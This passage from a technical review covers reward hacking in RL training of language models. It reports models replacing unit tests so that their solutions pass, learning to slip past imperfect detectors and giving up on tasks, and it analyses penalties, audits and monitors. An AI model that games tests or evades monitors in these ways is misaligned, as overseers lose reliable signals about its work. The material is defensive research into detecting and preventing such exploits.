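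Cheating developed in an unusual pattern, which appeared in five runs of each model. For about the first 10 steps, many responses replaced the tests with new ones that their own solutions failed. The models then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25. When those rarely succeeded, the models went back to replacing the tests, this time with versions that couldn't fail.

The rebound seems to have happened because the models earned too little reward without cheating. On easier problems, the Phi model never returned to cheating, although the Llama model did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. An early drop in cheating can be temporary, which is a reason to keep the detector running after exploits seem to have disappeared.

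To build the detector, they wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the task properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gave a "shortcut" direction. They scored each response by how far its activations pointed in this direction. (Their description takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, which would give every response to that prompt the same score, so they presumably mean the last token of the response.)

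They standardized the scores within each group to get a value $z$, and reduced the reward only when $z$ was positive. They compared an additive and a multiplicative reduction:

$$r' = r - \alpha z \qquad \text{and} \qquad r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Both apply before GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards. An exploit that passes has a reward of 3.5 before the reduction, and a failure that compiles has 0.5. If the exploit's score is one standard deviation above the group's average, it ends up with the following reward.

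| Strength $\alpha$ | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.62 |

Only the multiplicative version at a strength of 2 puts the exploit below the failure's 0.5. The experiments with Phi match this closely. Under the multiplicative version, the hack rate was 84.0% at a strength of 1 and 24.9% at a strength of 2, and it changed little at higher strengths. Under the additive version at a strength of 2, it was 64.8%.

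The table compares both versions, at a strength of 2, with other defences. One defence blocks the shortcut direction while the model generates responses. Another penalizes responses that a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flags as exploiting the grader. The accuracy figures are for LeetCode problems where the model couldn't change the tests.

| Training | Phi, hack rate | Phi, accuracy | Llama, hack rate | Llama, accuracy |
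|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the direction | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

With the same strength setting, the multiplicative penalty beat the judge on both Phi and Llama. Wu and Tang chose that setting using the Phi results, which favours the penalty on Phi. Results were similar on Qwen3-4B, where the hack rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1%, and on Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 75.2% to 16.0%. Locking the test file worked far better than any penalty (last row of the table). Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is the simpler solution and present their environment as a controlled test.

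The formula has two weaknesses. At a penalty strength of 2, an honest solution with a detector score just above the group's average loses its whole reward and ranks below a failed solution that compiles. The score is also relative to the group, so if all 16 responses are exploits, those below the average receive no penalty and training favours them over the rest.

### Detectors that make mistakes

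Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared detectors of different accuracy in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same rewards and the same kind of exploit, using ten random seeds per setting. Without a detector, every run ended in cheating. The standard penalty was 3, equal to the reward for passing, so $p$ is 1 in units of that reward.

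Their detectors examined every response, including failures. If the false-alarm rate is the same for all honest attempts, an attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $s - pf$ on average. It earns more than an exploit when

$$s > 1 - p(d-f)$$

The difference $d-f$ is the detector's J, the same measure used earlier for verifiers. The table applies this condition to several of the researchers' detectors. Two are artificial, made by flipping correct labels at random. The judge is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and they trained the probe on examples of deception from other tasks.

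| Detector | $d$ | $f$ | Success rate needed, $p=1$ | Success rate needed, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 20% | Any |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 70% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% | Any |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 59% | 17% |

The policy solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% when cheating usually took hold. At the standard penalty, honest attempts therefore received more reward than exploits with the 90% detector (1.25 versus 0.8 in the environment's own units), about the same with the judge, and less with the probe. Most runs with the judge or the probe ended in cheating. Coding accuracy finished slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, in both cases far below the accuracy reached by training without the exploit.

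The calculation doesn't fully explain the results. The 70% detector has a worse break-even than the judge, yet the detectors with random errors matched or outperformed real ones of equal or higher accuracy, probably because random errors give the policy no pattern to learn.

Larger penalties suppressed cheating better, as the condition predicts, and a half-sized penalty did not reduce it. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so that nearly every response lost some reward, the policy in 40% of runs learned to give only wrong answers. The same arithmetic explains this, because a useless response that never triggers an alarm earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average if $pf$ is greater than $s$. With a penalty of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, giving up earns more on any problem the policy solves less than 20% of the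 time.

Easier problems reduced cheating because honest attempts succeeded more often. When the policy could solve about half the problems at the start, only 60% of runs without a detector ended in cheating. Doubling the length of those runs barely changed that share, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit.

### Penalizing or dropping flagged responses

A developer can also drop flagged responses from the training update. Like dropping responses with uncertain verdicts, this avoids penalizing honest responses that were flagged by mistake, but it doesn't discourage the exploits it removes.

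Suppose the other responses in a group have an average reward of 0.2 and the detector catches 80% of exploits. Without a detector, an exploit's advantage is about +0.8. If the training code drops flagged exploits, the caught ones contribute nothing and the missed ones still contribute +0.8, so the average is +0.16. Subtracting a penalty of 1.5 from each flagged exploit's reward instead makes the average about −0.4. Dropping flagged exploits makes the push towards the exploit five times weaker but can't reverse it, because the exploits the detector misses are still rewarded.

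Dropping exploits from the updates can fail even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues dropped every successful exploit, and cheating still took over in four of ten runs. Their labels counted a response as an exploit only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but had a correct solution stayed in the updates and earned full reward, so the policy still learned to replace the tests. If the true failure rate is 40%, an experiment with three runs would show no failures about one time in five.

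This suggests training detectors to recognize attempted exploits, whether or not they succeed. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so with 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. It measured how often a detector scored a response with a shortcut higher than an honest response to the same problem, where 50% is chance. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits did this 13% to 65% of the time, so some of them mostly ranked the shortcuts as more honest. Detectors trained on all attempts did it 96% to nearly 100% of the time. A strong penalty based on the policy's activations reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The detector stayed accurate as the policy changed.

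Dropping flagged responses is more attractive than penalizing them when false alarms are common. In a medical task, Wong and colleagues gave full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Their best probe setting flagged 75% of the responses that followed the wrong suggestion, but also 48% of the others. Dropping all flagged responses and using easier questions together cut the exploit rate by 22.4 points and accuracy by only 1.2. A penalty of 1 with the same probe would have removed almost half the reward for honest answers. But dropping so many responses leaves less data in each update.

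Developers of recent models use both approaches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a judge to examine submissions that passed the tests and gave zero reward to those the judge classified as successful exploits. This is a penalty of 1, so a group with only caught exploits and failures produces no update. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which covers a model for command-line work, excluded confirmed exploits from training and could send suspicious cases for further review.

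### When the detector becomes part of the verifier

A policy can also learn to avoid triggering the detector. During training, the verifier and detector act as a single verifier that gives full reward to any response that passes the original verifier without triggering the detector. Exploits that the detector misses are false positives of this combined verifier.

The average detection rate can hide this problem. If the detector catches every kind of exploit 80% of the time, a penalty of 1.5 makes each kind worth −0.2 on average. But the average rate can also be 80% when the detector always catches most kinds and never catches one, and that kind earns 1 whatever the penalty.

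In the second case, a KL penalty still limits the exploit to some extent. Suppose that on the example prompt the detector consistently misses one fifth of the exploits and wrongly flags 5% of the honest solutions. With a detector penalty of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum then has about 4% exploits, compared with 16.7% without the detector. The detector penalty doesn't change the odds of exploits to honest solutions among unflagged responses. With a weak KL penalty or none, the exploits that the detector misses could come to dominate.

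A detector is therefore most useful when the policy can't easily learn a pattern in its errors. Its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how learnable those errors are. On a fixed set of responses, the Qwen3 judge was 85.7% accurate and GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, 85.2%. But training with GLM 5.1 led to less cheating and a final coding accuracy of 19.4%, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3. Because the break-even depends on the detection and false-alarm rates, a developer should measure them again on responses from the current policy.

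A high detection rate also matters in training on preference data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that policies could become honest when a lie detector caught enough lies, but became more deceptive when it caught fewer. Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more exploits but also causes more false alarms, which is often worthwhile while $pf$ is small compared with the policy's success rate.

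In a task of writing short biographies, Wong and colleagues combined a lower threshold with a more capable judge and easier prompts. The policy had learned to invent facts because the reward gave too much weight to detail. The original judge did not reduce this, while the improved setup cut the exploit rate by 86.2 points. A fact-checking model could confirm 11% of claims without a detector, 32% with the improved judge, and 49% when the researchers instead corrected the weights in the reward.

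## Does reshaping remove the incentive or only delay the exploit?

A detector penalty can make an exploit earn less reward than honest work. Many other forms of reshaping only shrink the exploit's advantage or reduce it to zero. All three cases may look the same in a short training run, but a simple calculation shows how they differ later.

### The sign and size of the reward difference

Let $\delta$ be the exploit's reward minus that of honest work, after any reshaping. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels when one probability is divided by another. If $o_t$ is the odds of the exploit to honest work after $t$ steps, then

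$$\ln o_t = \ln o_0 + \eta\,\delta\,t$$

On the example prompt the odds start at 1 to 5, so the exploit becomes as common as honest work when $\eta\,\delta\,t$ reaches $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The table uses a learning rate of 0.01.

| $\delta$ | Steps until the exploit is as common as honest work | Odds of exploit to honest work after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 4,400 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,609 | 1 to 1.8 |
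| 0.01 | 16,094 | 1 to 4.5 |
| 0 | Never | 1 to 5 |
| −0.1 | Never | 1 to 14 |

Cutting a positive $\delta$ to a tenth makes the exploit take ten times as long to dominate, but it still dominates eventually. Training moves away from the exploit only if $\delta$ becomes negative.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model stops this process partway. The formula for the KL optimum gives final odds of $o_0\,e^{\delta/\beta}$, which the unpenalized update reaches after $1/(\eta\beta)$ steps. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 1,000 steps, so the last column of the table also gives the final odds under that penalty.

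The delay depends on the logarithm of the exploit's starting odds, so it grows slowly as the exploit gets rarer. At $\delta = 1$, an exploit that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 catches up after 1,382 steps, less than nine times as long as one that starts at 1 to 5. In real training, though, a rare exploit must first appear in a sample, which can take far longer than the delay the formula gives.

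The value of $\delta$ depends on what counts as honest work. On a pass/fail task, $\delta$ is zero if the exploit is compared with an honest solution. If it is compared with an honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$, a reliable exploit earns $1-s$ more reward on average, or about 0.9 more on the example prompt.

GRPO can also undo a reduction in $\delta$. Suppose a group of eight contains one exploit, three honest solutions that earn 1 and four failures that earn 0. If the exploit leads the honest solutions by 1 point, its advantage exceeds theirs by 1.44. If it leads by 0.1, the gap in advantage is 0.19. But once the policy stops failing, the exploit's lead is the only reward difference left in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. With two exploits and six honest solutions, the gap is 2.31 whether the lead is 1 or 0.1. Under GRPO, a smaller lead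 therefore delays the exploit mainly while many responses still fail.

### Applying the test to each method

The table compares an exploit that the original verifier accepts with an honest solution.

| Method | $\delta$ after reshaping | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap above what honest work earns | Smaller, still positive | Delay |
| Cap at or below what honest work earns | Zero | Tie |
| Any cap on a pass/fail task | Zero, as before | Tie |
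| KL penalty with a fixed reference | Unchanged | Limit |
| KL penalty with reference resets | Unchanged | Delay if $\delta$ is positive |
| Pessimistic ensemble, one member always rejects the exploit | Negative | Removal |
| Pessimistic ensemble, every member accepts the exploit | Unchanged | None |
| Failing grade for uncertain verdicts | Negative if the exploit leaves the verifier unsure | Removal |
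| Correction for random errors | Same sign as before | None, or faster exploitation |
| Detector penalty | Negative if the detector catches the exploit | Removal for that exploit |

On hard prompts, removal also requires the exploit to earn less than an honest attempt, as with detector penalties.

Gradient regularization doesn't fit in the table because it leaves every response's reward unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from how the policy learns, which also determines the outcome when responses have equal rewards.

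### How a tied exploit can still spread

Under the simple update, tied responses keep their odds forever. A language model doesn't behave this way, because changing its parameters to favour one response also affects others. Moya and colleagues worked out the consequences for a fixed verifier that accepts every right response. Let $p$ be the probability of acceptance and $q$ the hacked share, so the probability of a right response is $p(1-q)$. It changes at the rate

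$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. More acceptance adds right responses, and a growing hacked share removes them. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first.

On the example prompt, where $p$ is 0.12 and $q$ is 1/6, an extra percentage point of acceptance offsets a rise of about 7 points in the hacked share. When the verifier accepts 90% of responses and half of those are exploits, the same gain offsets a rise of only about 0.6 points. Correctness can therefore improve for a long time and then decline, while the reward rises throughout.

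The hacked share itself follows a second equation:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\|v_H - v_G\|^2\Big]$$

Here $H$, $G$ and $N$ stand for exploits, correct responses and rejected responses. Each $v$ is the gradient of a group's log-probability, the direction of parameter change that increases that probability fastest.

The last term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative and grows with the hacked share. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can have either sign. Suppose rejected responses are untidy, correct ones are tidy and exploits are tidier still. Learning to be tidy then helps exploits most, so the leakage is positive. If exploits are less tidy than correct responses, the leakage is negative and works against them.

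A small simulation with known labels shows how the two terms compete. In its main setting, the leakage stayed near −1 and the hack bias began at $4q$, so the hacked share should grow only if it starts above about 25%. Correctness improved throughout the run when the hacked share started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined from the start at 50%. Changing only the rejected responses also changed the outcome. With a hacked share of 30%, correctness declined early when the leakage was +1 and never declined when it was −3. Neither the verifier's accuracy nor the initial hacked share is therefore enough to predict what happens after a tie.

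### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot always detect the exploit from the prompts, responses and verdicts in the training record, even with a complete log of gradients and probabilities.

The proof compares two hypothetical worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is right and one where some are exploits. Both training runs start from the same policy and use the same random choices, so they sample the same response, receive the same verdict and make the same update. The same is true at every later step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that reads these records must raise an alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

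Knowing that exploits exist isn't enough to identify them. Any accepted response could be an exploit in one possible world and correct in another, with the same record in both, so a monitor will misjudge it at least half the time in one of those worlds. Control can't be guaranteed for the same reason, because a correction that makes exploits rarer in one world makes correct responses rarer in the other.

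Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, used a similar argument for agents that move between states. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If any error is possible, then for every world with true rewards $R$ there is another with true rewards $1-R$ and identical readings. An agent behaves the same way in both, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half of the largest possible loss.

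An agent can do badly even when errors are rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where most states have high true rewards and at most two give false readings, but those readings make the worst state look best and the best state look worst. With 100 states that could be affected, the long-run loss is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that knows the readings may be false and tries to infer the true rewards does just as badly as one that trusts them.

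These results all concern worst-case guarantees. A defence can still work on a particular task if the developer knows more about that task, for example that cheating always involves editing a test file.

Moya and colleagues also apply their argument to penalties. They show that if exact training starts at the reference model, the KL divergence never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate, and the exploit's probability changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. This bound is loose. On the example prompt at $\beta = 1$, it allows the exploit's probability to rise by 66 percentage points, although the exploit makes up only 4.5% of responses at the KL optimum. To guarantee a rise of at most 10 points, the bound requires a $\beta$ of 44.

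The bound also limits the size of the change but not its direction, so a penalty can still bring back exploits that training had suppressed, as it did in the multiplication experiment.

### Auditing some of the accepted responses

Both papers avoid their impossibility results by adding another source of information. Everitt and colleagues let an agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another, so the shower is no longer the only source of evidence about itself. The agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2k$ states of which at most $k$ give false readings, since most of the readings are then correct. Judge models are a poor fit for the second condition because they share so many errors, but a trusted audit is closer to meeting the first.

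Moya and colleagues use audits that reveal whether an accepted response is really right. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance probability and $h$ the gradient of the exploit probability, estimated from the audits. Their projected audit correction changes the parameters in the direction

$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. A simpler version uses $g - \lambda h$, which is exactly the gradient for a reward that deducts $\lambda$ from every exploit. It therefore makes $\delta$ equal to $-\lambda$. Auditing a random quarter of accepted responses and counting each exploit found four times gives the same result on average.

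The extra term in the projected version removes any part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, so if the correction slows the growth of exploits, it speeds up the growth of correct responses by the same amount.

They tested both versions on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where copying a wrong hint earns full reward. The table gives percentages of all responses after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

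| Training | Accepted responses audited | Right | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | One quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction | One quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The projection helped early: after five rounds of full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct with it, compared with 65.6% for the simple version. It gave no advantage by the end, so the audits seem to matter much more than the projection.

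The test favoured auditing because the audit labels were always right and exploits made up 39% of responses at the start, so even a small audit found many. An exploit that appeared once in 10,000 responses would probably escape 72 audits. The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary training that uses only the audited labels as the reward.

The mathematical guarantee needs strong assumptions: exact gradients, a fixed verifier with no false negatives, audits that cover every exploit the policy produces, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training. Under these conditions, the hacked share $q$ at time $t$ satisfies

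$$q \le \frac{D}{4c} + \left(q_0 - \frac{D}{4c}\right)e^{-ct}, \qquad c = \lambda\kappa$$

where $q_0$ is the initial hacked share, $D$ is the greatest pressure from ordinary training towards exploits and $\kappa$ measures how effective the correction is. The influence of the initial share fades away, but the bound levels off at $D/4c$. The theorem therefore guarantees a limit, and removal only if ordinary training exerts no pressure towards exploits. If the verifier also rejects some right responses, correctness can fall even while exploits become rarer.

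### The case for accepting a delay

A developer needs a good model at the end of a finite run and may not care what would happen after a million more steps. If the exploit would take 5,000 steps to spread and training lasts 1,000, a delay may be enough protection.

Honest skill can also grow during the delay, which makes the exploit less attractive. Suppose honest attempts succeed 10% of the time at first, and their failure rate then falls according to

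$$1 - s = 0.9\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The exploit's lead over an honest attempt is also $1-s$, so it shrinks as the policy learns. Summed over an endless run, the lead is $0.9\tau$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\tau = 300$, the odds of an exploit against an honest attempt can grow by a factor of at most $e^{2.7} \approx 15$, from 1 to 5 up to 3 to 1. With $\tau = 100$, they can grow by a factor of only about 2.5, to roughly 1 to 2, so the exploit stays less common than honest attempts even though its reward is higher at every step.

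Reshaping can have the same effect as faster learning. Suppose $\tau$ is 300 and a penalty halves the exploit's reward. The exploit then earns more on average than honest attempts only until those attempts succeed half the time, at about step 176. Its odds peak near 1 to 3.6 and then fall. The penalty eventually removes the incentive, although on the first day of training it would appear only to delay the exploit.

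This favourable outcome requires the policy to keep attempting the task honestly. If exploits replace honest attempts, as the "python" trigger did in the planted-error experiments, the policy stops getting better at the task and the exploit keeps its advantage. The argument is therefore stronger for tasks that the policy already solves fairly often. Wong and colleagues' runs on easier problems support it, since doubling their length barely changed the share of runs that ended in cheating.

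A useful delay must also slow the exploit more than it slows legitimate learning. Multiplying every reward by a tenth, without GRPO's division, slows both tenfold, so the developer gets the same sequence of models using ten times the compute. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training with judge models that score responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. It checks for this problem by tracking the full training reward alongside a stronger judge's score. If a defence narrows the gap between the two judges only because the policy has learned less, the training reward will be lower too.

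### Measured times to exploitation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long an exploit takes to appear by giving a judge known biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical questions. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They dated the exploit to the step at which both the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had clearly risen.

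The odds ratio in the table compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature tended to accompany real success. The task score comes from IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploit takes hold | Final task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
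| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The bonus was 0.5 in every run, yet the exploit took hold as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so the size of $\delta$ alone can't predict the delay. Features that accompanied real success spread sooner, probably because training on the task made them more common before the bonus had much effect. In two further runs, the policy never adopted the feature, though Wang and colleagues suggest it may have needed more steps.

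Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 also only partly matched the simple formula. The policy found the feature sooner with a larger bonus. But the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every bonus, whereas the formula predicts more than a threefold difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard to write, since the untrained policy managed it only 66% of the time when asked. GRPO's division may also have offset part of the change in the bonus.

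An exploit that appears late is not always mild. On both tasks, the exploit that took longest to appear went with the lowest final score. Training without a bonus raised the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4. With each of the two early exploits, the score still ended slightly above 42.8, but with self-praise, which appeared at step 460, it fell to 36.1. A feature that conflicts with good work may take longer to learn and do more harm once the policy adopts it. Each feature had only one run, so the link between lateness and harm is only suggestive.

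The same setup can also produce very different delays. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a pass/fail judge in which 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses that were locked in within about 170 steps. A developer who tested one of the other five runs would have had little warning of the collapse.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping requires a sign that the policy has begun to get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested several possible signs while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, decided which rubric criteria each response met. Three frontier models served as a reference panel that did not influence training.

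Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the policy's newly credited criteria were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes these estimates conservative.

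The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, or nearly so. On HealthBench, however, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. These numbers partly support the case for delay, since most of the improvement survived even though training continued past the peak. But the peak could not be identified from the training reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes fewer resources than the panel, called the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses per question, and measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. The gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria without the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and its best point fell within 100 steps of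 the panel's. The measure is useful, but an error of up to 100 steps is large when the peak comes at step 200, and the evidence covers one run per setting. It also needs a written rubric, which most pass/fail tasks lack.

Another approach is to search the training log for signs of an exploit. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from their six exploited runs, without revealing the bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. It found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Each run cost about 5 cents to search. Monitors that read each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs.

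This would let a developer return to an earlier checkpoint, but the planted features were easy to see in the text, and an exploit that resembles honest work would be harder to find. The comparison covered only runs with an exploit, so it didn't measure false alarms. The result is compatible with the impossibility proof because the agent used its own knowledge of what good responses look like.

Even a strong panel can miss the right stopping point if it uses the same flawed rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel's scores improved until near the end. When its members applied the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so adding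 material raised the score more than avoiding mistakes did. Stopping training when the panel's score fell would not have prevented most of this decline.

Audits of true correctness avoid that problem, and they can also estimate whether an exploit is growing before it takes over. Suppose a developer audits 400 accepted responses at each of two checkpoints and finds a hacked share near 17%. The change in the log-odds has a standard error of about 0.19. In the simple model, a $\delta$ of 0.1 moves the log-odds by 0.001 per step, so the trend exceeds two standard errors after about 380 steps, whereas the exploit doesn't reach half of accepted responses until step 1,609. The audits can reveal a slow-growing exploit only if the policy already uses it often enough to appear in the sample.
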